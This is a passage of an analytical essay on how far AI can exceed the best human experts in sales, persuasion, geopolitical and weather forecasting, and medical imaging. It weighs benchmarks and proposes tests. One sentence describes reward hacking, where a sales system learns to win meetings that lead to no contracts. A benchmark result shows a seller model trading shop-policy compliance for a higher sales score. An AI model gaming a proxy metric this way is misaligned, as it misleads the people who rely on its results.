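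Tannenbaum also tested Javo on SalesLLM, a benchmark in which another AI model plays the customer. Javo scored 7.01 out of 10, compared with 6.88 for sellers with at least five years' experience, 6.21 for the best general-purpose model, and 6.13 for sellers with one to three years' experience. Each group of sellers had only 12 people, and the choice of simulated customer strongly affects the results. When the benchmark's designers scored the same models with two different simulated customers, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.24.

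A simulated customer also can't return the product. Tannenbaum trained a version of Javo without the examples that teach it to stick to the shop's catalogue and discount rules. Its selling score rose slightly, to 7.13, but its success rate on a separate test of following shop policy fell from 73% to 58%. Someone choosing by selling score would pick the version that a real shop could not safely use.

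### Persuading people against their own interests

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They also argue that the only sure way to test an AI application is to build it and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. By that standard, scores against simulated customers are weak evidence of superhuman sales ability.

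Most of the experiments don't test the prediction, because the people in them gave nothing up. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, the loan renewals in the 2019 experiment were attractive offers, and the platform's customers mostly kept what they bought. These results show that AI can persuade, which makes the prediction somewhat less likely to hold, but a person who buys a useful product after a good explanation has acted in their own interest.

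Debt collection comes closer, since repaying means handing over money, and there trained humans did better than the AI. This result fits the prediction but gives it little support, because the AI was old and many borrowers were probably better off paying, since it spared them late fees and a damaged credit record.

The donation experiment is the best evidence against the prediction. People gave away money they could have kept, the human persuaders were professional fundraisers, and an effect three times as large is surely meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that the stakes were tiny and that plenty of people are glad to give a few pence to a children's charity. Unlike a fraud victim, someone who wants to give isn't acting against their own interests. The fundraisers also had to type, though most of their experience probably came from talking to people.

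I would therefore treat the prediction as weakened for small sums in text chats and untested for large ones.

Researchers could test this directly without harming anyone. They could ask participants how much a shopping voucher is worth to them, then offer each one a choice between the voucher and a larger sum in cash, such as £20 against a voucher the participant values at £12. A trained seller or an AI, assigned at random, would try to talk them into taking the voucher, with both following the same rules about lying. The score would be the share of participants who chose the voucher. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the experiment and pay those participants the difference. Repeating the test with larger amounts would show whether an AI's lead persists when people have more reason to be careful.

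### What would count as superhuman

An AI seller would be superhuman if it reliably earned more revenue per randomly assigned lead, after refunds and cancellations, than the best human sellers. None of these experiments has shown that. Suppose an AI sells to 6% of its leads at $200 each and keeps 75% of those sales after refunds and cancellations, while a top human seller sells to 5% at $210 and keeps 90%. The AI makes a fifth more sales but earns $9.00 per lead, while the human earns $9.45.

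The human sellers have to be known to be good. The organiser could rank a company's sellers on a year of randomly assigned leads, invite the top few, and then compare them with the AI on new leads. Their old results would overstate their skill, because the top sellers in any year have usually been lucky as well as skilled. Both sides should have the same customer data, prices and authority to give discounts.

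Each human seller should get only as many leads as they can handle. Otherwise the AI will win by answering customers who would have waited in a queue, as the chatbot did on the shopping platform. A company can measure that benefit separately by giving both sides the same budget. At Tannenbaum's prices, $3,400 pays for 1,000 conversations with staff or nearly 57,000 with Javo. If conversion rates were equal and enough people wanted to talk to the AI, it would make more than 50 times as many sales.

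Buyers should also be satisfied enough to come back. The organiser could follow both groups of customers for at least a year, count repeat purchases at full price, and ask a random sample whether the product was worth the money. Pushing for a sale and finding the right product are separate skills. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a small pilot with five invented shopping cases. An AI model told to act as a sales representative proposed a concrete next step in all five, compared with two under ordinary instructions. It clearly recommended the right product in three cases under both sets of instructions. Five cases are very weak evidence, but a seller that got better only at pushing for a sale would look good in the first month and worse after a year of follow-up.

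Finally, the lead has to last once buyers know they are dealing with an AI. Companies often have to tell them. California has a law on disclosing bots, and the European Union's transparency rules for AI systems that talk to people have applied since August 2026. Knowing whom the AI works for may also matter. Tannenbaum cites a 2026 study in which explicit signs of a profit motive lowered what people would pay for products recommended by an AI, relative to those recommended by a human. A trial should therefore disclose the AI at the start of every conversation and run long enough for any novelty to wear off.

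Buyers can also use their own AI. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments won by making more claims than a person could evaluate in 15 minutes, but a buyer's AI assistant could check 37 claims in seconds while looking up rival offers. An organiser could test how much this matters by giving such an assistant to a random half of the buyers. If the AI seller's lead over the best humans disappeared in that half, it had depended on buyers being unable to evaluate all its claims. Any lead that remained would have to come from knowing the products better or finding the people who need them, and would be much more likely to last.

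## Forecasting world events: the dispute over how much headroom is left

Forecasters give probabilities for events such as elections, wars and court rulings, whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Some researchers think the best human forecasters are already close to as accurate as chance allows, so AI can hardly do better, while others expect AI to become well more accurate than them within a few years.

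### Irreducible error and the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower is better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, and the second is the headroom. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, of which only 0.01 is headroom.

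That difference looks small or large depending on the comparison. Closing it would cut the score of the forecaster who says 60% by less than 5%. But someone who says 50% to everything expects a score of 0.25, so the forecaster who says 60% still has a quarter of the possible improvement over that baseline left to make (0.01 out of 0.04). A difference this small is also hard to detect. With independent events like this one, a test would need about 660 questions to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that the perfect forecaster is better.

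Nobody observes the true probability of an event, and it depends on what the forecaster could have known. Good calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, doesn't show that a forecaster has reached the limit. Suppose forecasters give each of 1,000 events a 70% chance, and 700 happen. Their calibration is perfect, and their score is 0.21. But somebody who read the local newspapers might have been able to separate the events into 600 with a 90% chance and 400 with a 40% chance, for a better expected score of 0.15.

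### The case for little headroom

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human limitations, mainly speed, severely hold people back in only a few real-world thinking tasks. They think that in many others, irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. They also don't say how large a lead would be meaningful, so a small AI lead would not settle whether their prediction was right.

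The essay offers no measurements for this claim, but an older study, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), does. It compared prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with very simple statistical models. For American football, the crudest model used only the fact that home teams usually have an advantage. A better one added each team's share of wins in its last 16 games. For films, the crudest model predicted average takings for every film, and the better one used the number of cinema screens and web searches for the film.

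| Prediction | Crudest model's error | Better model's error | Market's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final points difference, football | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Whether the home team wins, baseball | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Opening-weekend takings, films (log scale) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, so the football markets' predictions were typically off by about 13 points. The markets were only 3% better than the simple model for football and 6% better for films. An average of football fans' predictions came within 1% of the markets. Goel and colleagues concluded that nearly all the predictive power comes from a few facts, and that there may be rather severe limits to prediction.

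They anticipated the objection that football leagues try to keep games close. When they looked only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, the simple model's error was 13.5 points and the markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2, so the gap was still small. But the study compares the methods only with one another, not with the best possible forecast. Two methods that rely on the same facts will get similar scores, however much useful information they both lack. The small gap does show that few bettors had much better information than the model, because bettors with such information could have made money from it and moved the price.

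Daniel Reeves, a co-author, restated the case in July 2026 in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He thinks most predictions people care about are roughly as hard as predicting next month's weather, because small causes that nobody can track grow into large effects. He expects AI forecasters to become slightly but not significantly superhuman over the next couple of years.

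### Alexander's reply

In August 2026, Scott Alexander answered Reeves in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He put the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. His main objection is that sport is designed to be unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner.

He also points out that the football result looks larger compared with other improvements. Knowing which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, half that amount. The film model already distinguished blockbusters from films showing on three screens, so little of the easy improvement was left for the market.

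In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from answering 50% to every question. On Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions are mostly geopolitical, the professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. They have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as would be possible if the sports result applied directly to geopolitics.

This rules out the direct transfer but leaves largely open how much room is left. Many geopolitical questions are easy, such as Alexander's example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, which anyone can answer with near certainty. Such questions increase everyone's lead over a coin toss. On a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0.25 and lower is better, the professionals score about 0.12, and the dispute is over how much of that 0.12 a better forecaster could remove.

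*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people can't judge how random the world is from their own limited understanding. It cites protein structure prediction, where humans had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good example of a human limit that looked like a natural one, but it is a weaker guide to elections. A protein's structure is largely determined before anyone predicts it, whereas an election a year away can still depend on events that have not begun.

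### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tries to estimate the best possible forecaster's score. He uses a scale adapted from Metaculus, on which answering 50% to every question scores about −20, the average person 0, the best AI forecaster in mid-2026 about 30, professionals about 35, and perfect foresight 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, at 40 to 50.

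Each of his three "anchors" assumes that the best possible AI would improve on the best humans by as much as some other advance improved on what came before it. To show what the scores mean, he imagines a market, dominated by skilled forecasters, that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. He then estimates the probability each AI would give that event on average.

| The AI's lead over the best humans is as large as | Ceiling | AI's average probability |
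|---|---|---|
| the markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's lead over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| three pawns in chess | 85 | 62% |

An average improvement from 50% to 54% reflects larger moves in both directions. A well-calibrated AI would produce it by assigning 64% to half of such questions and 36% to the other half, which would lower its Brier score on them from 0.25 to 0.23. For the highest anchor, it would assign about 74% or 26% and score 0.19. The difference between 50% and 74% would matter to someone deciding whether to build a factory in a country that might go to war.

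The second and third anchors depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The figure of 50 comes from the team's own track record page, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement, and a reviewer told him that 40 was more realistic in messier conditions. The second anchor is set as far above Samotsvety as Samotsvety is above the professionals. A score of 50 puts the team 15 points ahead of the professionals and the anchor at 65, while a score of 40 reduces the lead to five points and the anchor to 45.

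The third anchor is even more sensitive to Samotsvety's score. Alexander reckons that a three-pawn handicap is about three times the difference between the world chess champion and an average grandmaster, so he adds roughly three times Samotsvety's lead over the professionals to Samotsvety's own score. The result is 95 if Samotsvety's score is 50, but only 55 if it is 40. His figure of 85 corresponds to a Samotsvety score of about 47.5.

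The first anchor requires converting errors in football scores to Brier scores and then to the Metaculus scale. Alexander says he based parts of the scale on napkin maths that relied increasingly on AI. He also ignores that equal steps on the scale don't represent equal progress, though he says most of the distortion is below zero.

More seriously, none of the three comparisons has a known connection to what AI can learn about world events. Chess, for example, has no element of chance, so better play can always get closer to perfection, while irreducible error may stop a forecaster much earlier. Alexander accepts that AI could turn out much better or much worse than the past technologies he uses. The comparisons show that a gain that sounds disappointingly small could still be valuable, but they provide little evidence that AI can achieve it.

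### Where AI forecasters stand

Metaculus has run the most direct comparison by having its professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professionals. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
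|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Chance could easily explain the summer difference (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest lead for either side. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

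The bots caught up faster than a February forecast might suggest. Metaculus (2026) projected then that AI systems would pass its professionals by mid-2027, but the projection was for standard models with a simple prompt. The best bots add software that searches the news, runs several models and combines their answers. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, this software helped about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

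ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and on those Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters. The other half ask about regularly published data such as share prices, where AI has the advantage of processing many figures quickly.

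The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the institute had to use statistical adjustments to compare them with AI systems answering later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams, so matching individual superforecasters does not refute it.

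The ForecastBench results are also hard to interpret because the questions come with a recent market price, which a forecaster can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed 527 entries and found that 442 scored clearly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own AI models scored 51.5 without the price in their instructions and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

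Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with Brier scores about 0.02 better than the market price, though the superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 questions. If both leads are real, there is some headroom above market prices, and the best human and AI forecasters have gained similar amounts of it. Their similar scores could mean that both are near a common limit, or that AI is passing the human level as it continues to improve.

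An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

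The cup is weak evidence that AI has passed the best humans. Many of the best forecasters don't enter, and each cup has only about fifty questions, far too few to detect small differences in skill. In the spring cup, humans took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, that bot was around 40th, according to a July post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

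Claims of trading profits are harder to interpret. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so the profit seems well established. Luck could have contributed, because a gambler who staked everything on fair bets would do this well about once in 55,000 attempts, and millions of people use such markets. A full list of the bets would help separate luck from skill.

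Even a profit due entirely to skill wouldn't show that AI is more accurate than the best people, because an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person may need hours for one. Summer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the result because his AI had already made most of the easy profits. FutureSearch reported a gain of 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio, which is small enough to be luck. Both companies sell forecasts, so they have a reason to publicise gains, and traders with bad results rarely publicise them.

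Most of these results concern questions that resolve within months. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that in a test about a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to share prices if a particular party won an election. Nobody has rigorously tested AI forecasters over several years. Alexander also says that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Errors that keep going in the same direction can probably be reduced, so there is probably headroom at least in forecasting AI progress. Some experts, however, regard the run of errors as a single large miss.

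Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, gives another reason to expect some room above humans. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he notes that AI forecasters still fail to read some web pages, misapply probability and miss connections that people would make. If systems with these faults are already level with professionals, fixing them should put the systems at least slightly ahead. Reeves expects this too, so the argument supports a small lead more than a large one.

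### What would separate the two views

If several different AI systems levelled off at the same score just above the best humans, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor, while continued gains would count against them. In July, Alexander expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. The best standard models have improved by about 0.9 points a month on the Metaculus scale. At that rate, the leading systems would reach about 56, Alexander's lowest anchor, in two years if they are now level with the professionals at 35.

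A plateau in one system would be weak evidence that forecasting had reached its limit, as with a pause in the speedrun records. If systems with different models, data and methods all stopped at the same score, the most likely cause would be the unpredictability of the events themselves. But the systems could still share a weakness, since most of them read the same news. Some startups are trying to avoid this. Mantic buys data that standard models can't easily get, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide whom to believe. A plateau would be stronger evidence of a limit if such additions, better language models and more research time all stopped improving the forecasts.

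Disagreement between systems can reveal headroom before the events happen. If one forecaster gives 60% and another gives 80%, at least one of them is wrong. Whatever the true probability, the average headroom above the two is at least a quarter of the squared difference between them, or 0.01. Averaging this figure over several hundred questions gives a minimum for the headroom. Agreement, however, doesn't show that the headroom is small. When Alexander asked whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The minimum implied by these forecasts is almost zero, but all three forecasters may have overlooked the same thing.

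Human teams need to make new forecasts every season on the same questions as the AI. Professionals already use AI for research, so organisers would need one team restricted to simple tools, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and another free to use anything. They should also keep running an older AI system, unchanged except for its access to current news. If the questions became harder, its score would fall too, so organisers wouldn't mistake the change for a plateau.

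Both sides should agree on thresholds in advance. A reasonable rule for late 2028 would be to call it a plateau if several unrelated systems all lead the professionals' team by less than five points, and to call a lead of 20 points substantial headroom. One season's margin of error is too wide to establish that a lead is under five points, but combining four seasons of similar size would reduce the margin to about three points.

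The two sides would still disagree about what a plateau in forecasting meant for other work. Alexander thinks it would make similar limits more likely in persuasion and research. Reeves regards forecasting as an exception and expects AI to become far better than people at most other things. Reeves has the stronger argument, because a limit caused by chance is weak evidence about tasks such as writing kernels, where chance hardly affects the result.

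## Ranking domains by headroom, reach and value

Anyone choosing which domains to automate, fund or watch needs to know how large each domain's headroom is and how certain that estimate is, whether a machine can reach it, and what it is worth. A very poor answer on any one of these is enough reason to drop a domain. Chess programs have gone far beyond the best humans, but better chess is worth little. Sorting matters to almost every computer program, but for short lists, known methods already use the fewest comparisons possible.

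### Cheap checking and fast feedback

A machine gets better at a task by making many attempts and keeping what works, so it needs a way to tell which attempts worked. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the results closely track real quality, and they show which of two imperfect solutions is better. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* adds that the machine must be able to start over after each attempt.

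A kernel meets all these conditions. A test takes milliseconds, and a failed attempt does almost no harm. Suppose instead that a company wants to get better at negotiating contracts that take six months to sign. It can try many approaches at once on different customers, but it can't build on the results until those customers have signed or refused. Twenty rounds of improvement, which a kernel search can finish in a day, would take ten years, and by then the product and its rivals would have changed. The results are also noisy, because a customer may refuse simply for lack of money. And every bad approach risks losing a customer.

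Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of tests for a program. The company could likewise look for an early sign, such as a second meeting, that predicts a signature. But a system trained to get second meetings may learn to get ones that don't lead to signatures, which is reward hacking. Some tasks have no reliable shortcut. Wei points out that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it on the general population takes years.

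Wei's prediction that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check is too strong, because easy checking doesn't always help a search. A computer can test a guess at a 128-bit encryption key almost instantly, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and the test doesn't show whether a wrong guess is close. His narrower prediction, about problems with all five properties, doesn't cover this case.

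### Can an imitator beat the people it imitates?

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives five reasons why language models need not stop at the human level, even though they first learn by predicting text that people wrote.

A model trained on human answers can outperform the people who gave them, partly because averaging removes noise. If three radiologists each read 90% of scans correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right on 97% of scans. A model that learns to predict the most common answer can do about as well as that vote. Specialisation also helps, because people mostly write about what they know. In Cunningham's example, a system could learn to read children's scans from a paediatric radiologist and animals' scans from a veterinary one, and outperform either of them across the whole set.

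A model can also combine what different people know. Suppose two people know that three numbers add up to 10. One also knows that the second number is 3, and the other knows that the third is 2. Only someone who knows what both people know can work out that the first is 5.

Machines may find patterns that people miss in the same data. In research dating from the 1950s, simple statistical formulas made better clinical judgments than experts when both had only a few facts. People can also often recognise good work they couldn't produce, and a system can learn to produce it from their ratings. In one experiment, raters preferred a model's summaries to human ones 70% of the time, though Cunningham notes that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

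How far a model can get by imitating people depends on what counts as beating humans. Cunningham distinguishes between beating the typical person, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person, and whoever is best on each question. Averaging people's answers and drawing on their different specialist knowledge can be enough to beat the best single person. To beat the best person on every question, a model has to combine facts, find new patterns or use knowledge that people can't put into words. In 2023 Cunningham had no clear example of a language model answering a question that no human could. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that most people share, and a model learns worse answers if people often write about things they don't understand.

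The objection is weaker now that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that a reasoning model first learns by imitation, then by reinforcement learning, in which it tries to solve problems and learns from the results. The human level is not a barrier as long as the check on those results can identify a solution better than any human's. AlphaEvolve used a search with an automatic check to find a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that beat a record from 1969. The objection still largely holds where no such check exists, and Karpathy says that creative and strategic tasks lag behind because they lack one.

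### What an improvement is worth

Headroom in one part of a job is not headroom in the whole job. If a step takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. This formula is known as Amdahl's law. Doubling the speed of a step that takes 20% of the running time makes the whole 1.11 times as fast, and doubling the speed of the same step again adds only another 6%. Even if the step took no time at all, the whole would be only 1.25 times as fast.

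The formula weights a step by the time it takes, which is misleading when the step determines whether the rest of the work succeeds. Suppose a drug company spends $1 billion a year on trials of ten drugs, and one in ten works. Choosing the ten takes 1% of the budget, so halving that cost would save 0.5%. But if better choices raised the success rate from 10% to 12%, the cost per working drug would fall from $1 billion to $833 million.

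A small edge is also worth a lot when someone can use it many times. A trader who wins 51% of even-money $1,000 bets makes an average of $20 a bet, or $2 million over 100,000 bets.

### Weather forecasting

The atmosphere limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, but researchers have only estimated where that limit lies. Small errors in the measured starting conditions grow until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. Because the smallest errors grow fastest (the butterfly effect), each further improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by less. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and his colleagues put the limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes at about two weeks, according to Penn State. Reliable forecasts then reached nine or ten days, leaving room for four or five more days.

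That estimate assumes a nearly perfect model and starting errors a tenth as large as those at the time, according to the team's *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), which answers two critics of the method. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite other estimates of 15 to 23 days and also challenge the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 past forecasts by the AI model GraphCast to match what had happened. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a set of 61 forecasts, some skill remained after 33 days.

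Forecasters could not use this method, because it requires knowing the outcome. It is also weak evidence about the atmosphere itself. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, so much of the adjustment probably corrected GraphCast's own faults.

The AI weather models tested in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lack the butterfly effect, which is another reason for caution. Their training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn how those processes affect large weather patterns without the rapid growth of errors. This improves their forecasts. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves one hour at a time shows something like the butterfly effect and gives useful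 forecasts for only two days. Skill that lasts a month inside an AI model may therefore depend on the model leaving out error growth.

Researchers once badly underestimated what machines could do in weather forecasting. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but current models typically learn from about 40. The weather provides an objective outcome every few hours, and models can practise on past days, where mistakes do no harm. They also learn from the weather rather than from forecasters' opinions, though most use reconstructions of it made by physics-based models and inherit the errors. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that also learns directly from satellites and weather stations, but the claim that it achieves record accuracy comes from its own developers.

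Hurricane track forecasting allows a comparison between AI and human experts, who see many models' forecasts before issuing their own. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues found in *Forecast Verification Report* (2026) that a Google DeepMind model's Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 were slightly better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the model's forecasts were better from two to five days ahead. Average official errors there had levelled off in recent years, which could have been mistaken for a limit on accuracy.

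The lead has since grown. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones. Its forecasts of wind strength were only about as accurate as the official ones, and in the 2023–25 seasons human forecasters were better than the available models at predicting which storms would strengthen rapidly.

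Accuracy is only part of a forecast's value. Officials deciding on an evacuation also need a forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours, and the AI model's track for Hurricane Lowell in September jumped around far more than the official one. The difference probably reflects the human forecasters' deliberate caution more than a fault of AI, since AI forecasts are less jumpy than physics-based ones, according to a newsletter from ECMWF, the European weather centre.

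Comparisons between AI and physics-based weather models have given mixed results. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found ECMWF's physics-based system substantially better than its AI system at every range, though routine statistical corrections to both removed much of the gap. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* describes a study in which AI models underestimated the frequency and severity of record-breaking heat, cold and wind. But in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), AI models beat the physics-based system at every range, although by less after the same kind of correction. A fair comparison therefore has to use corrected forecasts and the newest models of both kinds.

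### Reading medical images

When experts disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show how much better anyone could do. In 2015 Joann Elmore and her colleagues reported that 115 US pathologists diagnosing breast biopsies from slides matched the consensus of three experts 75% of the time. The figure was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells are abnormal but not cancerous. Working alone, the three experts had matched their own later consensus 90% of the time.

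These results suggest little headroom on clear cases and possibly a lot on borderline ones. But part of the disagreement is about where to draw the line between two categories, and more accurate perception can't settle that. The image also limits the best possible score, because nobody can find a tumour that leaves no trace in it. Any estimate of the overall headroom is therefore a guess.

Whether a machine can reach this headroom depends on where the correct answers come from. Experts' labels are plentiful, but Cunningham points out that if we treat human judgment as the truth, we can't tell when machines have passed us. Biopsy results and later medical records would show this, but they can take years to arrive, and doctors usually order a biopsy only when they suspect something. Cunningham suggests testing machines on pictures whose content the tester knows, such as clear photographs that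 have been blurred. A hospital could do something similar with old scans that its radiologists had judged normal, some from patients who later developed cancer and some from patients who stayed healthy. A system that reliably told the two groups apart would have found something the radiologists missed, and the test would put no patient at risk.

More accurate cancer detection could be highly valuable, since a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. But finding a tumour earlier helps only if earlier treatment works better.

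### A shortlist

The table lists the most promising domains first. An entry marked "calculated" follows from a proof or a formula, one marked "estimated" is based on measurements, and one marked "guessed" is based mainly on judgment. For kernels, the human level is the best existing code.

| Domain | Headroom above the best humans | Reach | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected kernels | Often a factor of two or more (estimated) | High: quick, safe tests (estimated) | Small for each kernel, large for hundreds together (guessed) |
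| Weather forecasting | Four or five more days of useful forecasts (estimated) | High: frequent outcomes, decades of records (estimated) | Large (guessed) |
| Medical images | Small on clear cases, perhaps large on borderline ones (guessed) | Medium: the best answers arrive late (guessed) | Large (guessed) |
| Sales | Perhaps a factor of two in useful sales per lead (guessed) | Medium: fast feedback in online shops, slow for contracts (estimated) | Large for one company, smaller for all sellers together (guessed) |
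| Much-tuned kernels | At most a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 on long inputs (calculated) | High, but gains so far are mostly a few percent (estimated) | Large for each percent gained (estimated) |
| Geopolitical forecasting | Anywhere from very little to a lot (guessed) | Medium: AI is level with professionals, but outcomes take months (estimated) | Large where people repeat similar bets or decisions (guessed) |
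| Chess | At least 2.4 pawns (estimated) | Already well above humans (estimated) | Very small (guessed) |
| Comparison sorting, up to 11 items | None (calculated) | Nothing left to reach (calculated) | None (calculated) |

The order is a judgment, because multiplying each domain's scores for headroom, reach and value would also multiply their errors. If each score could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be off by a factor of seven, so two domains whose products differ by less than that are effectively tied.

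When a domain's rank depends mostly on a guess, it makes sense to measure before building anything. A free trial with a few hundred leads would replace the guess about sales, and the test with old scans would do the same for medical images. Neglected kernels don't need this step because their bounds are quick to calculate.

### Are domains with a lot of headroom rare?

Gietelink Oldenziel's argument about persuasion and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about forecasting suggest that large headroom is rare and mostly found in formal domains such as chess and mathematics.

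Alternatively, large headroom may be common but visible only where performance is easy to measure. An Epoch AI essay on Moravec's paradox, the observation that formal reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement, lends this view some support. It attributes the paradox to evolution, which had a very long time to improve sight and movement but little time to improve abstract reasoning. The essay uses this explanation to predict which jobs AI will automate first, but it also implies that people are probably closer to the limit in skills that evolved long ago than in newer ones, such as mathematics and much of office work. According to the essay, people are particularly bad at managing large organisations.

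The author calls this picture speculative. Part of the evidence is the large gap between typical and top performers, which doesn't measure how far the top performers are from the ceiling. Management is also very hard to test, because a chief executive makes few major decisions, and the results take years to appear and depend heavily on the market.

Informal domains with good measurements are a better test. An AI model has beaten expert forecasters on hurricane tracks by a wide margin, and AI models beat elite debaters at persuasion in text. Football, however, has little headroom, since betting markets hardly beat a very simple model. Formal domains vary just as much. Sorting short lists has no headroom, and AlphaEvolve failed to improve on engineers' rules for a compiler. Formality therefore seems a poor guide to headroom. These few cases can't show what share of all domains has a lot of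 headroom, because researchers tend to study tasks where they expect to succeed.

The view that headroom is common but hard to measure fits these cases somewhat better, but it is harder to refute, because its supporters can always say that nobody has measured a disappointing domain well enough. They could make the view testable by naming informal domains that will soon be measured well and predicting the results. Geopolitical forecasting would be a good choice, since a lasting plateau there would count against the view.

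## Testing whether a system has exceeded human experts

Suppose a company claims that its AI outsells the best human sellers, or reads scans better than any radiologist. Most of the work of testing such a claim comes before collecting any results. The steps below are in the order an organiser should take them, because people can easily skew late decisions towards the answer they want.

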